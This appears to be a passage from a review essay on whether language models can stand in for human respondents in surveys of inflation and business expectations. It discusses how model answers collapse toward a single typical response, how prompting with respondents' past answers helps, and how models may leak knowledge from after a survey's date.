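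When a trait has an obvious bearing on a question, as religious values do on a question about religion, the model exaggerates the difference between groups because it has plenty of text about what such people are supposed to think. Little writing connects being a man or a college graduate with a particular inflation forecast, which may be why Rillo's personas all answered alike. In both cases the model gives nearly the same answer for everyone who shares a profile. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) measured this on a question about abortion in the American National Election Studies. In 80% of demographic subgroups, fewer than 5% of the synthetic respondents from GPT-4 or Llama's 405-billion-parameter model departed from the subgroup's most common answer.

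### Why the answers converge

Researchers have blamed the similarity of models' answers on the training that turns a model into a helpful assistant, on personas with too little detail, and on the text that all models learn from.

The suspicion about training goes back to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which put 1,498 questions from Pew Research polls to nine models, all now long out of date. Some had only learned to continue internet text. Others had been trained further on human feedback, in which people rate a model's replies and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, one of the models trained on feedback, typically assigned more than 99% of the probability to a single option. Its answers looked like the views of liberals and moderates with the minority opinions removed. For example,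 it gave approval of Joe Biden a probability of over 99%.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits James Bisbee and colleagues with showing in 2024 that model answers vary systematically less than human ones. Bisbee's team had GPT-3.5 rate social and political groups from 0 to 100 in the role of 7,530 participants in US election surveys. The average ratings were close to the human averages. But when the researchers regressed the ratings on personal traits, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign.

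*SimBench*, a later study by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), compared 13 models before and after tuning, using questions from 20 collections of surveys and experiments. A model scores 100 if it matches the distribution of human answers perfectly and 0 if it does no better than guessing that all options are equally popular. On questions where nearly everybody agrees, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as human disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions tuning lowered the score. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that learning to continue text penalizes a model for ruling out anything people write, whereas human feedback rewards one preferred reply. They estimate that tuning raises the score by 6.5 points through better instruction-following and lowers it by 1.7 by narrowing the answers. Household inflation forecasts range from falling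 prices to rises of 15% and more, so they are probably among the questions where this narrowing does the most harm.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) tests Qwen3-14B on 200 factual questions, before and after tuning. Ten answers to the same question fell into an average of 9.3 groups of similar replies before tuning and 3.6 after. Factual questions usually have one right answer, so much of that narrowing may be an improvement, and the figures can't be carried over to opinions or forecasts. When Ku and colleagues stripped the safety training from three open models, the effect differed greatly between model families. Suchecki and Florès call human feedback a plausible but unestablished cause of what they observed.

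Thin personas would produce collapse even without such training, because a best guess about a person is an average over everyone who fits the description. Ku and colleagues showed this with ordinary statistical methods on a Taiwanese election survey from 2024. A logistic regression given five demographic facts about each respondent predicted 47.0% of answers correctly, compared with 46.6% for always guessing the most common answer. Its predictions had only 0.38 times the spread of the real answers. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was also given 28 of the respondent's other answers. It predicted 58.3% correctly, with 0.72 times the spread. The three language models, given the same 28 answers, had between 0.67 and 0.85 times the human spread.

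More information about the person does not remove the problem. The newest models in Huang and colleagues' tests had each household's own history and still chose the most common outcome too often. Half of the unemployed workers in one task were still unemployed a month later, but Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicted this for 94% to 100% of them. On five of the nine tasks with categories to choose from, GPT-6 Astra gave the most common outcome for every case. If "still unemployed" is the likeliest outcome for each worker, predicting it every time produces the most correct guesses, but the predictions as a group then show nobody finding a job. Part of the problem therefore comes from the researcher, who asks for a best guess about each person and then treats the guesses as a sample of people.

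The evidence for shared training text is the weakest. Santurkar and colleagues found that untuned models from two companies both leaned towards people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. They suggested that the models had learned from similar snapshots of the internet. But if shared text were the main cause, different models should also agree with each other. Zarifhonarvar's seven models gave average inflation forecasts from 2.0% to 4.0%, and Suchecki and Florès found that each of their models shifted all its answers by a different amount. Shared text may well explain why models have similar stereotypes of the rich, the old or the religious, but it does not give them the same average person.

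### When an average is enough

An optimist can accept nearly all of this, because many policy questions are about averages. A central bank often wants to know whether expectations are rising, so a cheap panel with little noise is attractive. Wu and colleagues present the low variance of their estimates as an advantage. Anesti and colleagues argue that models can match individuals poorly and still estimate the aggregate well, and point to evidence that averaging many bad guesses can produce a good one. Suchecki and Florès reject synthetic copies of individuals, but think their results support using models to explore the likely direction of opinion, test questionnaires and compare broad segments of the population.

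The reply holds when the question concerns the typical answer and someone has recently checked the model's typical answer against people's. Judging by Rillo's correlations, inflation fits this description better than house prices do, although thirteen months is a small sample. It also matters whether a policymaker wants the mean or the median, because the mean answer in the New York Fed's survey is well above the median, and a panel that clusters around the typical answer can match only the median.

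The reply fails when people's actions depend on how far their forecasts are from the middle. Suppose households buy a car early if they expect inflation of 10% or more. At least one in ten respondents in the New York Fed's data expects that much, but nobody does in a synthetic panel whose answers all lie between 2.5% and 4.5%. A shock that adds one percentage point to every forecast raises both averages equally, but only the human panel has anyone close enough to 10% to cross it. Goldfayn-Frank objected on related grounds to treating low variance as a virtue. Disagreement affects how monetary policy reaches the economy, and the amount of disagreement changes with inflation, so a panel without it misses something central banks want to watch.

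Some results that look like averages also depend on disagreement among respondents. Wu and colleagues estimate the slopes in their experiment by comparing respondents who began with different forecasts. When nearly all respondents begin with the same forecast, the slope rests on small differences that may be mostly chance. Using models to study how one answer relates to another is riskier still. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes regressions that were fitted on synthetic respondents to predict people's performance from their attitudes and engagement. When tested on real people, the regressions did worse on average than assigning everyone the human mean.

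Using a model for a pilot study can also lead researchers to recruit too few people. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many respondents a researcher would need to be nearly certain of detecting a rise in hostility between US party supporters since 2012. They got 33 using the spread of GPT-3.5's answers, but almost ten times as many using real survey data.

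## The case for models that start from people's past answers

Demographic personas leave out whether a person is usually an optimist or a pessimist, but anyone who runs a repeated survey can see this in the person's earlier answers. Supporters of a middle position in the debate argue that a model given those answers in its prompt can predict a particular person and not just a type of person. Such a model extends a human survey, for instance to dates between two waves, but still depends on the survey for the earlier answers.

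Most of the evidence comes from business. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, simulated the CFO Survey person by person, using unpublished individual answers. They wanted to predict each CFO's answers, right or wrong, rather than what the economy would do.

### Inside one prompt

The study covers 6,075 survey answers from 2002 to 2025, in which finance chiefs of public companies rated their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. For each answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced its own in the role of the same person at the same company on the same date.

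Every prompt opens with the same instructions, which tell the model to use only information available by a cutoff date and to search the web for the company under the same restriction. The model is told to consider the firm's results, its guidance to investors, analysts' reports, the industry and the wider economy. If the person has answered before, it is told to treat those answers as "a strong prior on this individual's style, optimism bias, and level" and depart from them only when newer information clearly contradicts them.

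The second part describes the person. Graham and colleagues print an example with the names removed, in which the cutoff is 15 February 2024. The executive works for a company in the Midwest with sales of $1 billion to $4.9 billion, 2,500 to 4,999 employees and more than half its sales abroad. The executive answered 55 in the first quarter of 2023, 58 in the second and 60 in the fourth, and gave no answer in the third. The prompt lists these answers, their average (57.7) and the model's own forecasts for the same three quarters (54.3, 56.7 and 59.0). The model must reply with a single number.

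Anyone could make a sensible guess from this, about 58 to 60, without knowing anything about the company. The method's value therefore depends on how much the model improves on that guess.

Each history contains up to 12 answers, all from the previous 12 quarters. The researchers ran each prompt three times and used the mean. Replies to the same prompt had a standard deviation of about two points, so random variation between replies has little effect on the results.

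Leakage is a smaller worry here than in studies of past inflation, because the survey answers being predicted were never public and Duke University's contract with OpenAI bars the company from training on them. The model's training data could still have included how the economy turned out. As an informal check, the researchers looked at the early 2020 wave, with a cutoff of 14 February. Optimism did not fall in either the model's answers or the executives', although the pandemic was weeks away from shutting down much of the economy.

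### What the history adds

Across all 6,075 pairs, the model's scores explain 27% of the variation in the executives' answers. They explain 10% when the prompt contained no earlier answers, 33% when it contained one to three, and 49% when it contained more than three.

People who answer a survey for years may be easier to predict, so Graham and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt and regenerated the forecasts for a fixed set of 3,594 responses. The company profile alone, web search alone, and the two together each explained about 10% of the variation. The history alone explained 31%, rising to 36% with the profile and 38% with web search as well.

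Including respondents' past answers also restored most of the spread in the model's answers. The disagreement ratio was 0.26 for first-time respondents, 0.90 for those with a history and 0.75 for the whole panel. The model can tell optimists from pessimists largely because the prompt includes their past answers.

Changing the model made little difference. Graham and colleagues repeated the exercise with Gemma 4, an open model from Google DeepMind that ran on a university computer without web search. It explained 26% of the variation, compared with 27% for GPT-5.4.

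Changing the question made a bigger difference. The model explained 24% of the variation in executives' optimism about their own company, but only 7% of the variation in the revenue growth they expected over the next year. Among people who had also answered the revenue question in the previous quarter, its forecasts were no longer statistically significantly related to the answers. The method may therefore work poorly for inflation, because a question about an expected percentage change is more like the revenue question than the optimism one.

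### Scores that need correcting

"Explained" has a technical meaning in these results. The researchers fitted a line,

actual answer = a + b × model's score,

and measured how well the line fits. If the scores were right as they stand, the slope b would be 1. It was well below 1, so when the model rated one executive ten points above another, the real gap was smaller. Someone who replaces a survey with a model uses the scores uncorrected, and their error can be worked out from the published figures. Compared with giving everybody in the group the same average answer, the squared error is

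1 − 2R²/b + R²/b²,

where R² is the share of variation explained. A result of 1 means that the scores are no better than that constant.

| Earlier answers in the prompt | Responses | Variation explained (R²) | Slope (b) | Squared error of uncorrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,237 | 10% | 0.37 | 1.20 |
| One to three | 2,236 | 33% | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| More than three | 1,602 | 49% | 0.74 | 0.57 |

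For executives without a history, the uncorrected scores were about 20% worse than predicting the same answer for all of them. This understates the model's error, because the formula ignores errors in the average level, and the model's average was 56.6, compared with 60.1 for the executives.

The problem is mostly how the model's scores move over time. Its scores for first-time respondents hardly differ within a quarter, so roughly nine tenths of their variation must come from changes between quarters. Across the whole panel, the model's quarterly average also moved more than the executives' did, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points against 6.7. Without a respondent's history, GPT-5.4 answers much as Rillo's synthetic households do, like one average person whose mood follows the news, and in this case it follows the news too closely.

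The model's and the executives' quarterly averages move together. The model's average, the Michigan sentiment index and professional forecasts of growth together explain 72% of the variation in the executives' average, compared with 32% for the index and forecasts alone. But many of the model's prompts include finance chiefs' answers, which the other two measures lack. A fairer comparison would be with the CFO Survey's own average from the previous quarter, which the regression leaves out.

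### Copying the average

To test whether the model was only repeating what the person said last time, Graham and colleagues took the 1,980 responses from people who had also answered in the previous quarter and added the previous answer to the regression. The coefficient was 0.52 on the model's score and 0.22 on the previous answer. For the larger group of 3,832 with an earlier answer from any of the past 12 quarters, the coefficients were 0.58 and 0.09. The model's forecasts therefore contain information that the last answer lacks.

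The average of an executive's old answers, which is available from the prompt, also captures the persistence in those answers. Suppose that each executive has a constant level of optimism and that every answer is this level plus random noise. The average of four old answers then has a quarter of the noise variance of a single one, and once a forecaster knows the average, the last answer adds nothing. If a program simply took the average from the prompt, a regression on its output and the last answer would put all the weight on the output. The results for optimism about the executive's own company fit this pattern, with coefficients on the previous answer between −0.04 and 0.02. Graham and colleagues correctly conclude that the model's score already captures the persistence in people's answers, but the result does not show that a language model is needed to capture it.

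The researchers did not include the average in the regression. Their nearest control was firm fixed effects, which subtract each company's own long-run average from its figures. Since 97% of the companies had only one respondent throughout, this removes the executive's usual level. The model's score still predicted when a particular executive was more optimistic than usual, with a coefficient of 0.43, or 0.28 after the researchers also removed changes shared by all executives in the same quarter.

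This is good evidence that the model does more than report a fixed level. It is weaker evidence that the model does more than average recent answers, because people's optimism can drift over several years and such an average would drift too. The clearest gain that an average could not produce came from adding the company profile and web search, which raised the share explained from 31% to 38%. A regression on the average of past answers, the latest answer and a current sentiment index would show how much of the initial 31% could be explained without a language model.

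Huang and colleagues come closer to that comparison for households. They gave 13 language models each household's earlier answers and compared the models with a forecast of no change and with XGBoost, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees. They trained XGBoost on thousands of past cases of each task.

In one of the tasks, the model is given the inflation forecast that a New York Fed respondent made in the first monthly interview and has to predict the forecast in the twelfth. One respondent, aged 28, had expected prices to rise by 12.4%. Over the next eleven months they rose by 2.0%, and the prompt includes this gap. The person's final answer was 5.1%, between the earlier forecast and the official figure. Another task uses the Michigan survey, where the earlier answer is six to eight months old.

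Across all 18 tasks with numerical answers, which also cover spending, income and wages, the best language model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had errors 12% smaller than the forecast of no change. XGBoost's were 19% smaller. On the questions that ask for probabilities, as the New York Fed's main inflation question does, no language model improved on repeating the last answer. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, for example, did better than the repeated answer for people who had changed their answers, but they also predicted changes for people who had not, and those errors outweighed the gain.

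Past answers therefore make language models competitive with simple forecasts, but a conventional statistical model still does slightly better wherever there is enough data to train one. Unlike the statistical model, a language model needs no training on the question. This matters most when the question is new, but then nobody has past answers to it.

### Learning from answers to other questions

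Three studies from 2026 tested whether a person's answers to other questions can fill that gap. The most favourable results come from Germany. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, gave three open models up to 728 answers from each of 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel and asked the models to predict each person's answers to 183 other questions. When Alibaba's Qwen 3 had only basic facts about each person, its answers correlated with people's own at 0.30. The correlation rose to 0.59 when it had the full set of answers.

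Models predicted more accurately from a person's raw questions and answers than from a written summary of them, because summaries lose detail. For example, one woman chose the lowest of six points when asked whether she reacts with annoyance to people who distract her, and the summary reduced this to a statement that she does not. Questions picked at random worked as well as those on which people differ most.

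The test was easier than a forecast, however, because the 183 questions were drawn at random from the same year's questionnaires, so the prompt could include answers on closely related subjects. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of later answers. They gave models the earlier answers of people in a Dutch household panel to one set of questionnaires and had them predict the same people's 2023 answers to another. GPT-5.4 matched 48% of answers exactly with no information about the person, 51% with their background, and 53% with a profile and the most relevant earlier answers as well. Yet the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the human one fell by 42%, so the histories improved the match to the group much more than the predictions for individuals.

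In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) asked a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 to answer as people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain, given either seven demographic facts or about 175 survey answers. Two of the questions were about expectations.

| Correlation with people's own answers | Seven facts | About 175 answers | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
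| Chance of living to a given age | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Chance of working full-time after 63 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

The random forest, trained on the survey itself, again predicted individuals better than the language model did. But on the question about work, its answers were further from the human distribution than the language model's, as one would expect of a method that makes a best guess for each person.

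Using more of a person's past answers does not always make predictions more accurate. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite an experiment by Tianyi Peng and colleagues with some 2,000 Americans who had each answered about 500 questions. Predictions based on the full record were 74.8% accurate, compared with 74.6% for predictions based on 14 demographic facts. Predictions can thus be fairly accurate with almost no knowledge of the individual. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites a similar accuracy of 71.7% for simulations built from the same data, about 88% of the consistency people show when they answer the same questions twice.

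The finance chiefs were a better case because their histories contained their answers to the same question, in the same words, from recent quarters. Repeated expectation surveys collect such answers, which most other records about a person lack.

### If the surveys stopped

Graham and colleagues describe the model as a complement to the survey for three reasons. It does poorly for people without past answers, so it may give unreliable results for companies that have never taken part. Executives also know things that no public source contains, such as pending orders, cost pressures and changes of strategy. Finally, a model may make errors in economic conditions unlike those in its training data.

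They also expect the forecasts to get worse if finance chiefs stopped answering. The prompt includes only answers from the previous 12 quarters, so after three years without a survey, no executive would have a usable history. The model explains only about 10% of the variation for that group. Including older answers would delay this, but those answers would become outdated. Even though the survey has run for more than two decades, 37% of the responses in the study had no usable history.

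Household surveys provide fewer past answers per person. In the New York Fed's one-year panel, most members can have no more than eleven earlier answers, and new members have none. The Michigan survey interviews some people again after about six and twelve months, so they have at most two earlier answers.

A central bank could still interview part of its panel each month and let a model estimate the other members' answers. Their past answers would show who usually gives high ones, but not much about whether everyone's expectations had risen since last month, which is what the bank most wants to know. For that the model has to rely on the news, and in the CFO study its quarterly average swung too far. Over the study's 93 quarters, a ten-point rise in the model's average went with a rise of about six points in the executives' average. A researcher can scale down the model's movements, but has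 to estimate by how much from real answers, and the right factor may not stay the same in the next recession.

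## Are models recalling the past or forming expectations?

A household surveyed in June 2019 could not have known that a pandemic would close much of the economy the following spring, but a model playing that household today has been trained on text about the pandemic. If the model's answers resemble the household's, it may have worked out what such people would expect, or it may have drawn on text written later. This leakage could affect the optimists' best evidence, because all ten waves of the experiment that Wu and colleagues replicated fall within the period covered by GPT-4.1's training data.

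If a model were recalling past inflation rates, its forecasts would be close to actual inflation and would differ from those of households, who did not foresee the surge. GPT-4.1's median forecasts instead stayed between roughly 2% and 6%, as households' did, even though prices rose by 8.5% in the year to July 2022. It would be harder to detect whether a model was recalling the survey itself. The New York Fed publishes the survey's median every month and news agencies report it, so a model could match the median because the figure was in its training data.

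### Closed questions and open questions

To check that their date restriction worked, Wu and colleagues asked their 200 personas about six events: the September 11 attacks, the invasion of Iraq, the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, the elections of Barack Obama and Donald Trump, and the COVID-19 pandemic. For dates shortly before and after each event, each persona had to answer yes or no to a question such as "Do you know of Lehman Brothers declaring bankruptcy?"

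At the earliest date for each event, no persona answered yes. Closer to the event, 5% did for Iraq (February 2003), Lehman (August 2008) and COVID-19 (January 2020). Afterwards, between 98% and 100% did. Wu and colleagues attribute the early yeses to news coverage before the events, which is plausible for Iraq because newspapers had discussed an invasion for months. News coverage cannot explain the pandemic answers, because the question asked about "a global pandemic called COVID-19" and the World Health Organization did not announce that name until February 2020. A small amount of later information therefore leaked into the answers.

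Rillo asked Qwen3 1.7B similar questions. This is a very small model from Alibaba that prints its reasoning before it answers. The persona was a 45-year-old media analyst in San Francisco in June 2010. The model correctly answered that the analyst would know about the Lehman bankruptcy but not about Trump's election or Twitter's renaming to X. Its reasoning about Trump was that he "was elected in 2016, so the event is in the future".

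A yes-or-no question about an event after the survey date names the event, so a model can recall when it happened, compare that with the survey date and correctly answer no. To do this, the model needs the knowledge it is supposed to ignore. It can't check a forecast the same way. A forecast of 3.5% doesn't show whether the text that made it likely dates from 2018 or 2023, so a model that correctly places every named event before or after the survey date may still give a forecast shaped by later text.

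Rillo therefore also asked an open question, following a 2024 experiment by Suproteem Sarkar and Keyon Vafa. They asked GPT-4 to find risks in companies' earnings calls from before the pandemic, and it sometimes named pandemics. Rillo told two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, that it was June 2019 and asked each 250 times for an inflation forecast and three risks to the US economy over the next twelve months. A second set of prompts moved the date to June 2018. Rillo counted the answers that contained "COVID-19" or "pandemic", and repeated the count with "coronavirus", "disease outbreak" and "supply chain" added to the search terms.

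The most striking result is that 95.6% of Qwen's replies for June 2019 contained a term from the wider list. But that figure includes the model's reasoning, and "supply chain" was an ordinary worry while the United States and China were raising tariffs on each other. The rate was already 79.6% for June 2018, whose forecast year ended well before the pandemic. Llama's replies contained terms from the wider list more often for 2018 (40.8%) than for 2019 (24.4%), the opposite of what knowledge of the pandemic would produce.

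The narrow list is more reliable. For June 2018, no reply contained either term. For June 2019, 11.6% of Qwen's replies contained at least one when Rillo counted the reasoning, but only one final answer in 250 did. Some of the mentions in the reasoning may be reminders to leave the pandemic out, which a word count cannot distinguish from predictions. Rillo regards the rates as a lower bound because they miss any foresight the model does not put into words. This is reasonable for the narrow list, but the wider one probably overcounts.

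So a date restriction leaves the knowledge in the model and mostly keeps it out of the final text. Neither test measures how much that knowledge changes the inflation forecast, and Rillo did not ask GPT-4.1, a far larger model, the open-ended question. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) comes closer to testing the forecast itself. It keeps the economic statistics in the prompt the same and moves only the stated cutoff further into the past, to see whether the model obeys the instruction.

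### What models remember of the economic record

In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, tested how well a language model remembers past economic data. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, for quarterly US statistics going back to the 1940s, without web access. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. For the 2010s, the typical error was 0.15 percentage points for inflation and 0.07 for unemployment. It was much larger for the growth of GDP (1.07) and industrial production (2.6), where the model followed booms and recessions but missed most quarterly swings. Inflation, the subject of most expectation surveys, was thus among the statistics the model remembered best. Errors roughly doubled in the last year before the model's April 2024 cutoff, probably because books and papers about those months did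 not exist yet.

Telling the model which version of the data to use did not work well. Statistical agencies revise GDP growth for years after first publishing it, and a forecaster living at the time would have seen only the first figure. When Crane and colleagues asked for that first figure, the model's answers behaved like a mixture of about two thirds the first figure and one third the revised one.

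They also tested whether the model's estimates for one quarter reflected knowledge of the next. They told the model to use no data from after the quarter it was estimating, then compared its errors with the next quarter's surprise, which is actual growth minus what professional forecasters had predicted. Between 1990 and 2024, excluding 2020, a positive surprise of one point was associated with an estimate for the earlier quarter that was 0.16 points too high, controlling for current and past growth. They found no relationship without those controls, and they call the evidence preliminary.

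The model was also imprecise about release dates. For every day of a 60-week period starting in January 2014, Crane and colleagues asked it which month's figures were the latest available for 13 economic indicators. It was right most of the time for each indicator. But on 20.2% of days, most of its replies for at least one indicator named figures that the government had not yet released. In early January 2015, for example, it answered as if the December unemployment rate was already out. That would have been true in most years, but the release that month came late, on the 9th. When prompted to be less cautious, the model gave fewer outdated answers and more premature ones. Errors of a few days matter more in simulating a professional forecaster than a household, since few households follow the release calendar.

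Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) explain in *The Memorization Problem* that accurate forecasts for dates within a model's training period could reflect either skill or memory, and the forecasts alone cannot show which. In their tests, models recalled exact economic and financial figures from before their cutoffs, even when instructed to use only information from before an earlier date. Masking identifying details in the prompt did not prevent this either. They add that the memorisation researchers detect is only a minimum, because a model can hold a fact without reproducing it on request.

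They are concerned with accuracy, whereas a survey researcher wants the model to match people, including their mistakes. But the same reasoning applies to surveys, because their results are also published and a model could recall them. In the CFO study, optimism did not fall early, before the pandemic, and the individual answers had never been public. That makes its check stronger evidence than a good match with a famous survey.

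Comparing a model's results before and after its training cutoff shows how much memory can contribute. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), a model read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and predicted the companies' investment. Before the cutoff, its predictions were more informative for the companies and quarters whose outcomes it was more likely to have memorised. After the cutoff, this difference disappeared but the predictions were still somewhat informative, so the earlier results reflected both memory and skill.

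The result for inflation was less encouraging. In *ChatMacro*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in real time. These were mostly inaccurate and out of date, although its forecasts for past dates, when it was prompted to act as if it did not know the future, had been about as good as those from standard methods. Leakage is not equally serious in every task, since HouseholdBench found no drop in accuracy after the models' cutoffs when they predicted individual households.

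Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) argue in *Large Language Models* that a forecasting result is valid if the model's training data do not overlap with the period being studied. Economists can ensure this by choosing the right model and period, but a prompt cannot guarantee it.

### A surge the model had never read about

Anesti and colleagues at the Bank of England used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data end before the surge in British inflation. Inflation had averaged 2.6% a year over the decades the model could have read about. Nothing in its training data described price rises like the 17% for food and 88% for energy in the prompt for February 2023.

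They first checked the cutoff with direct questions. The model named May 2021 as its latest results from the Inflation Attitudes Survey, could not give British inflation for February 2023, and dated the start of Russia's operation in Ukraine to 2014. Direct questions have the weakness that Rillo exposed, but the researchers also ran a better test, removing the price figures from the prompt and leaving only the persona and the question. The model's average answer for inflation over the past year was then 3.2%, compared with 8.6% for people. With the figures restored, the model's average was 10.8%. The rise came from the prompt, since a model trained on data about the surge would not have needed the figures to give a high answer.

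Anesti and colleagues chose the model's temperature by comparing its answers about inflation over the past year with those of the 2,111 respondents to the November 2022 survey.

| Temperature | Mean (%) | Standard deviation | Correlation with the same person's answer | Unusable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.7 | 4.8 | | |
| 0 | 10.83 | 3.80 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10.73 | 3.91 | 0.04 | 0 |
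| 1 | 10.25 | 4.54 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 9.93 | 4.87 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 9.11 | 5.58 | 0.05 | 49 |

Higher temperatures brought the mean closer to people's, and at 1.25 the spread almost exactly matched theirs. The researchers judged 1.5 the best fit overall because the mean and standard deviation, taken together, were closest to people's. That setting also did well on the February 2023 survey, with a mean of 9.4 against people's 8.6 and a standard deviation of 5.0 against 4.9. However, the researchers needed the answers of 2,111 people to find the right setting.

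The improvement arose because, as the temperature rose, many personas that had reported inflation above 5% switched to reporting that prices had fallen, while few moved to the range in between, 0% to 5%. When Anesti and colleagues gave the model ordinary price figures instead of extreme ones, a higher temperature only spread answers into neighbouring ranges, as would be expected from the formula for temperature. The extra spread under extreme inflation therefore did not reflect human disagreement any better.

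High temperatures also made each synthetic person's answers less consistent. People who expect high inflation two years ahead tend to expect it five years ahead too, with a correlation of 0.72. For the model, the correlation was 0.74 at a temperature of zero but 0.16 at 1.5. No single temperature setting reproduced both how much people differ and how consistent each person's answers are.

The match on averages held only for the past year and, roughly, the year ahead.

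| Average answer, February 2023 (%) | Past year | Next year | Two years ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.6 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| GPT-3.5, temperature 1.5 | 9.4 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-3.5, temperature 0 | 10.8 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| GPT-3.5, temperature 0, no price figures | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

People expected the surge to fade, and their average forecast for two years ahead was back in its usual range. The model forecast that inflation would stay above 5%. Central banks most want such surveys to show whether long-run expectations remain anchored, and the synthetic survey would have wrongly indicated that they had not.

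When groups were compared, the model's answers about the past year's inflation were sometimes closer to the official statistics than to the public's answers. Its personas with a mortgage reported inflation 1.3 percentage points lower than its council tenants did. The official data imply a gap of 1.5 points, but in the survey the two groups gave nearly the same answer. The oldest and youngest survey respondents differed by almost five points, compared with 0.5 in the model's answers, and the official data show slightly lower inflation for older people. GPT-3.5 had evidently learned something about which groups face higher inflation, but less about which groups perceive it as higher.

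### How the model built its answer

If the model was not recalling the surge, it must have worked out its answer from the four price figures. To examine how, the researchers changed one figure at a time and compared the model's response with that item's weight in the official index.

Each additional point of inflation in food and restaurants raised the model's answer by 0.68 points, four times these items' weight of 0.17. The response to energy inflation was about three and a half times its weight, while the response to everything else was 0.77, nearly equal to its weight of 0.79. In a regression on the public's average answers from 2011 to 2021, the coefficient for food and restaurants was 0.32, about twice the weight. The public therefore also overweighted these items, but the model's coefficient was roughly double the public's.

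The model's response was also irregular. It did not react to inflation in "everything else" until that reached 2%, then reacted in proportion. At very high rates of food inflation, its answer stopped rising steadily. Anesti and colleagues conclude that the model has no complete internal account of how consumer price inflation works, even though its average answers look sensible.

Changing one figure at a time misses the way the figures interact. The researchers therefore used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the price components, and the winnings are the model's average answer. Let v be that answer when the listed components have their February 2023 values and the others are zero, with F for food and restaurants, E for energy and O for everything else. The share that belongs to energy is

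1/3 × [v(E) − v(none)] + 1/6 × [v(F,E) − v(F)] + 1/6 × [v(E,O) − v(O)] + 1/3 × [v(F,E,O) − v(F,O)].

The formula averages the change that energy makes over the six possible orders of adding the three components to the prompt. Energy comes first in two orders, last in two, and second in the other two, once after food and once after the "everything else" component. These counts determine the weights.

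| Contribution to inflation, February 2023 (percentage points) | Food and restaurants | Energy | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's answer (Shapley values) | 6.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Price rise multiplied by official weight | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

Food and restaurants account for more than half of the model's answer but only about a quarter of the actual inflation. Energy contributes 2.8 points, well above the 1.7 that the researchers found by changing energy alone, so high energy prices affected the model more when food prices were also high. The model's average was near the official rate partly because the model gave too much weight to food and too little to everything else. These two errors may not cancel in another episode, such as one in which rents rise but grocery prices do not.

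### Why the same test fails with newer models

Anesti and colleagues then repeated the question without price figures on later OpenAI models, using 200 of the personas and nine orderings of the answer options. The average answer rose by about 3 percentage points for each year later a model was released. Some of the models in this upward trend had the same stated training cutoff of September 2021. The researchers suspect that later training on human feedback added knowledge of the cost-of-living crisis that was missing from the original training text.

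This is good evidence that a stated cutoff can be wrong. It is weaker evidence against date restrictions, because the prompt that Anesti and colleagues print does not mention a date. Without one, a model whose training data include 2022 would be right to say that prices had risen fast. The trend was not permanent either. GPT-4.1's average forecast in Zarifhonarvar's experiment was only 2.0% before it received any information, though that question was about the coming year.

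The researchers also tried open models trained on old enough text, with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). None gave usable answers. One of Meta's OPT models, from 2022, responded that the option "risen by 13-14%" seemed to be a typing error. Others gave several answers at once or made up options. The clean result therefore depends on a single, long outdated model. Stronger models have later cutoffs, which leave only a short, recent period to test.

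### Models that have read nothing later

One way to avoid leakage is to train a model from scratch on text from before a chosen date. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, released a family of such models that can follow instructions. The earliest was trained on no text from after 1999, so researchers can test it on more than two decades of events that it cannot recall. They accept that limiting the training text makes the models weaker, and propose comparing them with ordinary models of similar size to estimate how much of an ordinary model's success comes from leakage.

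Anesti and colleagues tested the version whose training data ends in December 2021, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. This model could not have recalled later outcomes. It gave sensible answers when the prompt contained only the persona, but with the price figures added, it struggled to choose an option and repeated fragments of the figures. It was also very sensitive to the order of the options.

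Larger versions have followed. The models in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) have up to 4 billion parameters and were trained on up to a trillion tokens of dated web text. They come close to Google's Gemma 3 4B and Meta's original 7-billion-parameter Llama in common-sense reasoning and comprehension, but remain far behind current models. *DatedGPT* (2026) trained a separate model for each cutoff year on about 100 billion tokens and checked each cutoff by measuring how well the model predicts text from different years. The model with a 2020 cutoff gets steadily worse at predicting text from after that year, as expected if the cutoff works.

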